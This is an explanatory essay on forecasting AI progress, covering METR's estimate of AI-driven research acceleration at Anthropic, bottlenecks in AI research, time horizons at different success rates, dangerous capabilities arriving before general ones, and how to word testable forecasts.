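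The two figures can be compatible if AI also helps with work that people lead. If Claude's 26% took no time, the other 74% would need to go only about 1.3 times faster for an overall speed-up of 1.7. This is plausible because Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mostly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considers the polls very weak evidence and notes that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

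Outsiders can't check the assessment properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index behind the 1.9 may also overstate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check.

### Whether strong abilities can replace weak ones

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. Researchers have some choice, however. A team with poor judgement about which experiment to run might run 50 cheap ones instead. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when nothing can replace anything else. In a standard economic model, the speed-up in the example becomes

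[0.9 × 100^(σ−1) + 0.1]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0, this gives a speed-up of about 9, as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 as its main value of σ for research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The speed-up would then be about 35, with a range from 9 to 52. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well.

The parts of AI research that agents do poorly are at least becoming easier to identify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own work, estimates that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. The average is 46%, but if a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would complete all three without help only 7%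 of the time.

Judgement may be another bottleneck. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation for METR to use, and the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is the main bottleneck in machine-learning research. If so, models that program well could speed up that research considerably even if their ideas remain poor.

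### The same data at two success rates

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, which is messier than anything a program can score. It cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of research tasks AI could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would predict.

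OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. From March to October they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting METR's type of curve to each pair gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam. Both results come from the same four numbers, but they differ because the agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so they could be badly off. Researchers may also have given better agents harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

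On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, with the 80% horizon about five times shorter. If horizons double every four months, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after earlier models reached 50%. By the same curve, 99% success would come about two and a half years after 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds that if growth in computing power slows, higher reliability levels will be delayed more.

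### Dangerous abilities before general ones

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Earlier that year, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI.

The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

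OpenAI's classification and the experts' date are compatible, because the classification depends on one of the model's strongest abilities and the date depends on its weakest. Suppose there were only 25 occupations, and AI overtook the best people in one of them each year from 2026 to 2050. It would have overtaken them in just over half the occupations by 2038, and AGI by this definition would arrive in 2050. If the first occupation was hacking, that danger would arrive in 2026, 24 years before AGI.

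A dangerous system may still need more than one strength. Morris and colleagues argue that complex attacks usually combine reasoning, programming and knowledge of the target. They therefore recommend tracking both the capability floor and the fastest-growing strengths. Someone who watched only the floor could miss a jump in the ability to find software flaws, leaving banks and power grids less time to prepare.

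Other forecasts do conflict with a date of 2050. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. In their view, AI that is strong at AI research could quickly improve AI's other abilities, so the 25 dates in the example would fall close together. The surveyed experts answered in April and May, before METR published its assessment, and some may have changed their minds since.

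### Earlier forecasts about simple tasks

Few people who called a simple task a lasting barrier gave a date or a test. The clearest of the cases already described are below, along with METR's comparison.

| Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): matching a one-year-old's perception and movement would be difficult or impossible | Still largely true of handling objects, but no longer of recognising them |
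| Holson (2025): his household challenges would occupy roboticists for years | A robot completed 11 of the 15 within three months, though the average success rate was 52% |
| METR (2025): computer use was about two years behind software | Short tasks went from about 40% to 83.5%, but long ones remained hard |
| ARC Prize (March 2026): people would stay more efficient at its games even after AI learned to finish them | Within six months, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels |

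People who expected simple tasks to remain hard were mostly right about physical work but too pessimistic about tasks on a screen. However, four cases are not a fair sample, and people probably remember the forecasts that failed most dramatically. Forecasters have also been too optimistic, as they were about the first robot arms in the 1970s and about self-driving cars.

Experts can underestimate progress on complex work too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup either.

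How fast an ability is improving seems to be a better guide to its future level than how poor it is now. In 2025, AI was very weak at computer use but improving as fast as it was at software tasks, and short computer-use tasks soon became easy. Self-driving was improving much more slowly. But not every change can be predicted from a trend. The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, gave no indication of how far scores would rise by September.

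### Whether the gaps will close

Mowshowitz and Christiano take seriously the possibility that AI research done by AI will soon remove most remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues mention a version of this idea, in which a sufficiently advanced system improves its own learning until no relative weakness is left, but don't expect it to happen. In 2025 METR made a weaker prediction that doesn't depend on AI improving AI. It suggested that even in domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years.

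Alternatively, old gaps may close while new ones appear in harder work. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain uneven, and ARC Prize plans its tests assuming it can keep finding new gaps. In computer use, for example, most of the failures examined in the original OSWorld involved a misplaced mouse click. By 2026 the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* handled clicking and programming well, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

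Brooks expects particular gaps to last until robots can use touch, and LeCun expects particular gaps to last until AI systems have a proper world model. The results on screen-based tasks mostly support the idea that gaps change over time. They are much weaker evidence against Brooks's prediction, because none of the tasks requires a sense of touch.

### What a forecast should specify

The forecast "AI will use a computer as well as a person by the end of 2027" is vague enough that two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether it came true. A better version would be "By 31 December 2027, a publicly available model will fully complete at least half of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, on the benchmark's own harness, within 500 steps and without human help."

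The details are necessary because changing just one of them can change a score enormously:

| What changes | Model | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the computer tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% short, 20.6% long |
| Partial credit or full completion on OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% partial, 27.3% full |
| Python on BabyVision | Kimi K3 | 85.7% with, 55.1% without |
| Harness on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% adapter, 62.7% standard |

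GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores come from the same run. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists the run under its partial score, while Epoch AI reports full completion as its main figure for the benchmark. Each choice is reasonable, but a forecaster who takes the starting point from one site and the final result from the other could see a large change where there was none.

A forecast should also specify whether the model may reason in writing. *Think Fast* (2026) measured models that had to answer without written reasoning. Their horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the domain, which is considerably slower than METR's trend.

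The human baseline needs the same care. People succeeded at about 73% of the original OSWorld tasks, so a model could match them while failing more than a quarter of the tasks. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, but someone who already knows the code would often be faster. A forecast about replacing experienced staff therefore needs a stricter baseline than one about replacing a new contractor.

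How reliable a system needs to be depends on its use. A 50% success rate may be enough for a programmer who can check the result in a minute, but not for someone who wants an agent to pay bills unsupervised. Cost also matters. Claude Opus 4.8's best run on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task.

Finally, a forecast should state whether unreleased models count. Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 largely because it included models the public could not yet use.
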